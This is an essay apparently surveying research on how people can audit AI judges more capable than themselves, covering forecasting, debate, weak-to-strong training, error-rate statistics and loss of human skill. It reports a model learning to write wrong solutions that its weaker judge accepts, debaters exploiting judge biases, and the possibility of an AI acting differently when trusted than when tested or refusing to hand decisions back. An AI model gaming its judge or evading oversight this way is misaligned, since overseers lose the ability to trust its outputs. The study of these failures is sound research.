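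The theorem also assumes that the company chooses the items for true labels uniformly at random and wants an unbiased estimate of one model's score. Dorner and colleagues found that sampling separately from different kinds of question rarely got around the limit for leading models. Asking something narrower, such as whether an update has made a model worse, can help much more. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a way to check this. If the old and new versions give the same answer to 95 of 100 questions, any change in the score must come from the other five, so people need to label only those. An AI judge can suggest which of the five to check first. A bad judge wastes some of the labeling budget but cannot invalidate the result, because the guarantee does not depend on the judge being right.

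The halving limit applies to human judges too. Dorner and colleagues point out that if crowd workers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model they are judging, their labels are much less useful than correct ones. The limit is therefore a reason to keep a source of correct answers, and people can be that source only where they know the answers.

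## Evidence for judgments that people can no longer check

An AI judge that is better than its auditors will sometimes disagree with them, and the disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. A substitution test can't show this either, because it scores the judge by how well it matches people. The auditors need evidence that doesn't depend on their grading of each verdict. They might get it from later events, questions whose answers somebody else knows, arguments they can follow, or a long record without failures.

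### Forecasts that events can settle

People can audit a forecaster without being good at forecasting. If a program gives a 70 percent chance that a company will go public by March, they can wait until March and see whether it does. After a few hundred such questions, they can compare the program's record with anyone else's, even if they don't know how it arrives at its numbers.

By this standard, AI has caught up with the best human forecasters very quickly. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). A year earlier Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that the best language models still could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock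 Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers them close to human performance.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be about 6 points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The best bots are therefore roughly level with the best people, but these results don't show that the bots are better.

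The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July from a separate comparison with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It published the result as *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Events settle only some questions about the future, a limit Alexander (2026) describes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A conditional forecast predicts, for example, what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. If the city does not cut the budget, nobody can score the forecast. About a year before he wrote, the institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

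Causal questions are harder still. A forecaster might correctly predict that the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election, because an already bad economy would help them win and then persist. That forecast could be accurate without showing whether a Democratic victory harms the economy. The institute is studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what would have happened. Using the results for real policy would require assuming that skill at the game carries over.

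Alexander also reports that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. In September OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. One such surprise proves little, since things with a 5 percent chance do happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are more serious. A forecaster with an excellent general record may still be unreliable about AI, and people deciding whether to delegate need good forecasts about AI most.

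### From questions with known answers to the rest

When no later event will show which answer to a question is right, people can test a method on similar questions that experts can answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment, now known as sandwiching, that uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model to answer questions, and the experts check the answers. If the non-experts do nearly as well as experts would, the same method might work on questions that no expert can answer.

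The first results were encouraging: in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy beats the model only while people can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong.

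Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. They gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could talk to GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, and knew that it was usually right. They were right 55 percent of the time before talking to it and 71 percent afterward. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time.

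By these figures, people corrected 72 of the model's 192 mistakes but rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers. Some corrections took skill, such as the ability to get the model to contradict itself. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers caught more of its mistakes, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. In a second experiment, with GPT-4, people who researched its answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

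A human auditor can therefore worsen the judgments of an AI that judges better than the auditor does. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI that outperformed them usually did worse than the AI alone.

Weak-to-strong training tests whether a weaker judge can still usefully supervise a stronger model. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models often outperformed the weaker ones. This is possible because a strong model may already be able to do a task and need only to learn which task its trainers want. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the process as drawing out knowledge already in the model.

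The kind of mistakes a teacher makes matters as well as the number. If a weak model misjudges a tenth of the translations it marks, at random, the student has no pattern of errors to learn. But if the teacher always approves fluent translations that leave out a clause, the student may learn to leave clauses out. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) is about choosing weak teachers by what their students learn from them.

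Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, showed both the promise and the danger of training a model with a weaker judge. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's judgments of its solutions as the reward. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the test problems itself, and the stronger model reached 72.6 percent after training. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

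As training continued, however, the student learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy fell while its scores from the judge kept rising. The researchers noticed because they had the correct answers. A developer training a model on questions nobody can answer would see only the rising scores and not know when to stop.

Success with one pair of models is also weak evidence about a pair that is further apart in ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues tested four kinds of oversight, and all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. All these experiments need an answer key, so anyone who applies their results to questions without one must assume that the judge will handle both kinds of question the same way.

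### Philosophy without an answer key

For some questions, nobody has answers known to be correct, even for the easy cases. In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers AIs that do philosophy, by which he mainly means working out how human concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. People can learn something about long-range political forecasts by grading old ones, and they can test safety arguments on AI systems that could do little harm. In ethics, he points out, nobody ever gets such feedback. People can see how moral opinion has changed and where it has settled, but they can't tell from this whether it settled on the right answer.

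Some judgments may have no right answer. Carlsmith's example is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. People might extend their present moral practices to this case in several ways, none of them objectively correct, and still want an AI to do it in the way they would endorse. He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy". He admits that people reflect differently, so someone has to decide whose way of doing philosophy an AI should follow.

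He separates the ability to reason this way from the disposition to do it. A sufficiently advanced AI will probably know how people would extend their concepts but might not extend them that way itself. The tests of philosophical skill that Bentham's Bulldog suggested would mostly measure ability, and would provide much less evidence of how the AI reasons on questions where people can't follow it.

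Carlsmith thinks many of these questions can wait until people have AIs they can safely ask for help. People don't need subtle philosophy to recognize that an AI should not kill people or escape its developer's control, and they survive most philosophical mistakes. He is more worried about manipulation. Advanced AIs will be able to influence people in new ways, and people will have to judge which of these count as manipulation. They can't wait and see whether they approve of the result, because the manipulation could also have produced their approval.

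### Arguments a person can follow

A person who could not find an answer may still recognize a good argument for it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge, often a human, decides which one wins. If one AI defends a false answer with a long chain of reasoning, the other can point to the step that fails, and the human has to check only that step. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

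*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence that debate helps people. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each judge chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement half the time, did not improve.

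The percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had flipped coins, at least 53 would have been right about one time in eleven. The debates therefore corrected misconceptions but left individual judges not much better than chance. Combining judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

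An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped human judges, improving their accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser did not help. With debate, AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the people, at 78.5 percent compared with 70.1 percent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance. Whether an AI can replace the human judge of a debate seems to depend on the model and the subject.

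Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could change the outcome of debates that the evidence should decide. Two AIs argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to influence how judges read the rest. The facts of the story stayed the same. Across 369 human judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

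The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI model, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But they also told the debaters which tricks to use, and a model trained to win might find more effective ones. Judges were right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63 percent) than when it spoke second (41 percent). Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and those who did chose that side less often than the other participants. Participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest, so Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether instructions to examine the evidence would help.

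The two sets of findings are compatible because debate can move people toward the truth on average and still reward a debater for skill unrelated to the truth. This matters most when developers train models to win debates, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent weakness in the judge.

Kenton and colleagues observed this when they added a critic to their mathematics experiment. Without a limit on length, the critic soon won almost every time because the AI judge favored longer criticism. With a limit of up to 150 words, debate raised the student's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, closing about 45 percent of the gap to the model trained on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. But the limit sometimes kept the critic from giving a full explanation, and the researchers again needed the answer key to see that the limit had helped.

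Debate also assumes that the judge can understand the decisive step once somebody points to it. For example, a shopper can check that a bill adds up without being an accountant. If the dispute depends on a concept that no person can grasp, the judge will have to decide on style or reputation. If two basic values are on a par, neither side has a correct answer to defend, so the more persuasive side would win without showing that the other was wrong.

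### Records without a failure

An auditor could ignore the judge's reasons altogether and count its failures. If the judge fails on a proportion p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly look for the p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

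After 300 trials without a failure, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the judge fails no more than about once in 100 cases. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 if there is one failure. A judge that met this standard and gave a million verdicts a day could still fail ten times a day.

For rare decisions, nobody can collect such a record. If an AI has made ten decisions about whether to release a new model, all of them sound, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 26 percent. The trials also have to be independent. If 300,000 test cases are small variations on 300 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 300 cases would.

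The formula also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If auditors notice only a share d of failures, the limit becomes 3/(dn). Auditors who miss half the failures need twice as many trials, or 600,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, and if they miss every failure, no number of clean trials is enough. If training removes mainly the mistakes that reviewers catch, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, d may shrink while people come to rely on the judge more.

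All of this holds only if the judge behaves the same way when people trust it as when they test it. Random checks on real verdicts make any difference in its behavior harder to hide, but they cannot show how it will behave in a situation that has not yet arisen, such as the first time it has enough power to do serious harm.

### Which evidence each judgment allows

More research could fill some of the gaps in the evidence. Others will remain however good the research becomes, because the deciding evidence never appears, comes too late or would be too dangerous to collect.

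| Judgment | Evidence that exists | Evidence that could exist | Evidence that cannot exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Biopsies, later illness and randomized trials | Trials in which an AI reads scans alone; very long records of its errors | What would have happened to the same patient after the opposite diagnosis |
| Research quality | Proof checkers, repeated experiments and expert reviews | Tests on completed research that the judge has not seen and whose results have since held up or failed | An early outcome for work whose value takes decades to appear |
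| A person's wants | The person's own answers and choices, including later ones | Predictions made before an illness, compared with what patients say during or after it | A new answer from someone who can never answer again |
| Basic values | Surveys of what people value; checks on whether an argument is consistent | Comparisons with what people conclude after long reflection | An event that shows which values are right |
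| Alignment | Behavior in tests, logs of real work and experiments on models with deliberate flaws | A reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal activity; long records from low-stakes use | A safe trial of whether a powerful AI would seize control if it had the chance |

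## Loss of human skill and whether delegation can be reversed

Most ways of checking an AI judge need people who can still make the judgment themselves, if only to label test cases or recognize a failure. A hospital or company that delegates a judgment can lose those people without deciding to. Its staff stop practicing, so their skill fades and their audits catch fewer errors. Once the experienced staff retire, nobody is left to train successors. By then the institution may be unable to return the judgment to humans, even if everyone agrees it should.

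In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how operators lose skill in automated industrial plants and cockpits. Automation leaves them to watch the system and take over when it fails. A skilled operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them log the readings does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

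Former manual operators ran the first automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a worry that these plants relied on skills that later operators would never have. She also called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer that makes better decisions than people do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends her argument to AI agents and the people who oversee them.

### Doctors and pilots without the machine

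The most discussed evidence about AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before and some after their Polish clinics began using it to point out possible growths. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of the procedures done before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent of those done afterward.

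This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published criticisms. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that studies like this do not establish how large such effects are or how long they last.

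Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no similar effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the rise disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure.

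The Norwegian result is reassuring, but its margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent among the experienced doctors. Those doctors also did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. If both results are right, using AI may make doctors less effective without it, but the effect may wear off once they stop using it.

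Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up better than the thinking that manual flight requires. Auditing an AI judge is almost entirely thinking, so the pilots' cognitive skills are the more relevant comparison. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites this study along with a test of 126 randomly selected pilots, in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a manual approach than total flying experience was.

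### Learning to judge with AI help

A profession can also lose a skill because newcomers never learn it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Those who used AI did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

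Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. They chose their own approach, though, so the second group may already have been more eager to learn. The trial also measured how people learn a new skill in about an hour, which is little evidence of whether experts lose an old one over years.

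*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes other trials, which found both losses and gains in skill. Among roughly 1,000 high-school students, access to GPT-4 improved practice work in mathematics by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam taken without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In a trial with 211 people, those who had used an assistant did better on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. Fan concludes that existing measurements cannot show whether AI is eroding skill across a whole population.

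Few studies come close to testing the skill an auditor needs most, which is evaluating someone else's work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found no difference in how well people understood code they had studied with AI (an average quiz score of 3.22 out of 4) and without it (3.23). About half of the quizzes earned a perfect score, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

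In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 percent of students who had written a program without AI could accurately recall a line of it right afterward, compared with 48 percent of those who had used AI. This measures how well students remember their code, though, not how well they can judge it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about their confidence in checking answers, and treats their falling confidence as a sign that they were losing the ability. But people may also lose confidence because they have learned how hard checking is.

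Selection is another problem in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), because the people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles may have been weaker solvers to begin with. They later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. None of these studies followed experienced auditors for years while an AI judge did most of their work. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) therefore call irreversible decline a hypothesis and an open empirical question.

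### Finding a point of no return

Without such evidence, a model can at least show what would make a loss permanent. Gan and Gan simulate organizations that use an automated checker and decide how much human skill to maintain. With a weak checker, the organization catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first breaks down. With the best checker, the figures are 99.3 and 21.5 percent. The organization with the best checker counts the full harm from errors, but it lets skill decline because skill is so rarely needed. It starts retraining as soon as the checker breaks down, and after ten periods it is only six percentage points behind the organization with the weak checker. Its losses are reversible because the model assumes that training works no matter how little skill remains.

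Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume instead that people need existing skill in order to learn. Let H be human skill and D the share of work that people delegate, both between 0 and 1. Skill then changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which requires both practice (1 − D) and existing skill H, apart from a small capacity ε to relearn from almost nothing. When H is close to zero, learning almost stops, even if people take all the work back. The second part is forgetting. In their simulations, skill collapses once AI is about 85 percent as capable as human experts. They describe this threshold as a hypothesis because their data concern only how fast people forget. One of their forgetting rates comes from the disputed Polish study.

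A simpler illustration, with invented numbers, shows where a point of no return can come from. Suppose 100 people audit an AI judge and 80 of them are experts who could make the judgment unaided. The rest are trainees. An expert catches 90 percent of the judge's errors and a trainee catches 10 percent. Each year a tenth of the experts retire or lose their skill, and trainees take their places. In a normal year, a trainee has a 62.5 percent chance of becoming an expert, but only if both the teacher and the examiner are experts. If s is the share of auditors who are experts, and trainees get their teachers and examiners at random, s changes each year by

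0.625 · s² · (1 − s) − 0.1 · s

The share of experts, s, was steady at 80 percent before delegation because gains and losses of experts balance at that level. They also balance at 20 percent, but below that the profession loses experts faster than it can train them, however much everyone practices. If the auditors delegate everything and training stops, no new experts replace those lost, and s falls to 20 percent after just over 13 years.

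| Years of full delegation | Experts left | Errors that audits catch | Experts after 10 years of renewed practice | Experts after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 47% | 48% | 74% | 80% |
| 10 | 28% | 32% | 40% | 66% |
| 15 | 16% | 23% | 14% | 10% |

Nobody would notice when the auditors passed the 13-year mark. If the judge made 100 errors a year throughout, audits would have gone from catching 74 a year to catching 26, and managers could easily conclude that the judge had improved.

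This example has a point of no return because training depends on experts twice, to teach and to examine. If a collection of cases with known answers could replace the examiner, s² would become s, and the experts could recover from any level above zero. Radiologists could rebuild their skill this way, using old scans with biopsy results. People who judge alignment have no such collection, so their skill would be among the hardest to restore. People first developed these skills without expert teachers and could presumably do so again, but perhaps not before they needed the skills.

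### When people's values move toward the judge's

Auditors who have lost their skill may still want to catch the same errors, but a deeper change occurs if they come to prefer whatever the AI judge rewards. Suppose the judge favors confident replies about medicines more than pharmacists do. After reading such replies for ten years, pharmacists may come to find cautious ones unhelpful. If so, they will agree with the judge more often, and it will do better on substitution tests even though the judge has not changed.

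Testing people on cases with known answers can reveal a loss of skill, but not a shift in their standards when their own responses supply the answers. Retraining would not help either, because they would see nothing to correct. *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025) describes how a widely used technology can create a standard that everyone gets used to. Once institutions and policies have grown up around cars, for example, people start to accept cars as a fact rather than something to debate.

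Experiments have shown that AI can change people's opinions quickly. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those who had a writing assistant that favored one side wrote more in favor of that side, and their answers to a later survey leaned toward it. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

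Neither experiment tested people's basic values or the effect of using an AI judge for years. The second also shows that AI influence can be for the better. Still, if people form some preferences only when asked, an AI judge they consult every day has many chances to shape them.

Dated records would reveal such a shift. Suppose a panel and an AI judge disagree about 20 of 100 replies today. Ten years later, a similar panel rates the same 100 replies and disagrees with the judge's original verdicts on only five. Since the replies and verdicts are the same, the way people judge the replies must have changed. Comparing the later panel with people who had never used the judge would help show whether the judge caused the change.

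It would be harder to tell whether people had learned something or merely got used to the judge. They might be able to say what changed their minds, though people's explanations of their own choices are often unreliable. Preventing every change in values would be a mistake, since some present values may be wrong. A more sensible precaution is to keep some people away from the judge's influence, so that others can notice a change and argue about it.

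### Keeping delegation reversible

The most direct remedy for skill loss is to reserve some work for people. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. American nuclear regulators have a similar rule. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who works fewer must spend 40 hours under supervision before returning, and every operator takes a test each year. Aviation has been less strict about manual flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often they did.

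A little practice without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. In Park, Kim and Han's simulations with AI at 90 percent of human ability, working without AI one day in five raises lasting skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92 percent more skill, but 0.305 is still less than a third of the maximum. Working without AI two days in five raises lasting skill to 0.528. In the auditing illustration, keeping training at half its old rate would postpone the point of no return from about 13 years to about 45. Keeping training at 80 percent of its old rate would hold the share of experts at about 72 percent indefinitely.

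If the machine is better, reserving cases for people to practice on means that somebody receives the worse judgment. A hospital can avoid this by having doctors practice on past cases whose outcomes it knows. Trainees need this practice most, since AI tends to take over the routine tasks people used to learn from. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests tracking the skills of junior staff and giving them tasks just beyond what they can already do.

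Auditing random verdicts can both check an AI judge and give people practice, but a good judge makes few errors for them to find. If it is wrong once in 1,000 verdicts, an auditor who reviews 2,000 random verdicts a year will see about two errors. Gan and Gan suggest planting errors among sound cases and recording which errors people miss and which false alarms they raise. By their estimate, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could reveal a large shortfall in skill but not the skill lost in a single period. Bainbridge warned against making the machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Auditors should therefore know that some test cases contain planted errors.

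An organization also needs enough skill to last until new training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help. The organization has to start with about 37 percent more skill than the minimum to avoid falling below it. It could also ask its reviewers to be more cautious for a while. In the simulation with the best checker, letting the false alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent increases the share of errors caught at the start of a breakdown from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

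STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference, requires authors to explain their work. An author who can explain a proof has probably followed it, and following proofs is part of refereeing. The rule does less to protect the skill of finding flaws in other people's proofs. An author could also rehearse an explanation written by an AI. Questions from an expert would be a better test, but they would take time from the people whose skills are scarce.

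People may also need their skills because AIs could hand decisions back. AIs that had taken over a government's decisions might conclude that the handover was a mistake, finish a limited task and stop, or find that they could not make themselves trustworthy enough for the next task. This is a good reason to keep human institutions during a handover, even if they have little to do. But a parliament can keep its legal powers after its members have forgotten how to use them. Members who only comment on an AI's proposals get practice at comparing options, but not at devising them or carrying out a decision under pressure. Even a competent parliament could not take decisions back from an AI that refused to give them up.

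### Skills that nobody misses

Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at mental arithmetic, and AI judges might likewise replace skills that people can do without. Research on earlier technologies gives this view some support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the evidence of skill loss from AI with a large body of evidence from previous technologies that points the other way. Park, Kim and Han place calculators in the safe region of their model.

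The reply is right about many skills. A tennis club no longer needs line judges with sharp eyes if engineers can compare the automated calls with film of the bounce. Arithmetic is even safer to delegate because people can check the answer with a second calculator or a pencil. Schools still teach it, so most people would notice a restaurant bill that was ten times too high.

This argument is less convincing when a skill is people's only means of telling whether the machine works. People who can no longer recognize a bad safety argument won't notice the loss, because bad arguments will look fine to them. AI may also take over a wider range of skills than calculators did. Fan observes that when earlier technologies automated simpler mental work, schools could move on to teaching harder work. Students now delegate much of the harder work too. In a study of 574,740 student conversations with an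 AI model, creating something new accounted for 39.8 percent of what students delegated and analysis for 30.2 percent, more than simpler kinds of thinking did.

Some philosophers would object to losing a skill even if the machine never failed. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, describes an argument, based on Aristotle, that exercising practical wisdom is part of living well, so people who leave their moral decisions to machines lose something that the machine's good decisions can't replace. Yang thinks people will stay involved because machines cannot bear responsibility. That is too optimistic, since a person can be responsible for a decision and still sign whatever the machine recommends. The Aristotelian argument gives people a good reason to keep making moral decisions in their own lives, but much less reason to keep a machine from ruling on insurance claims.
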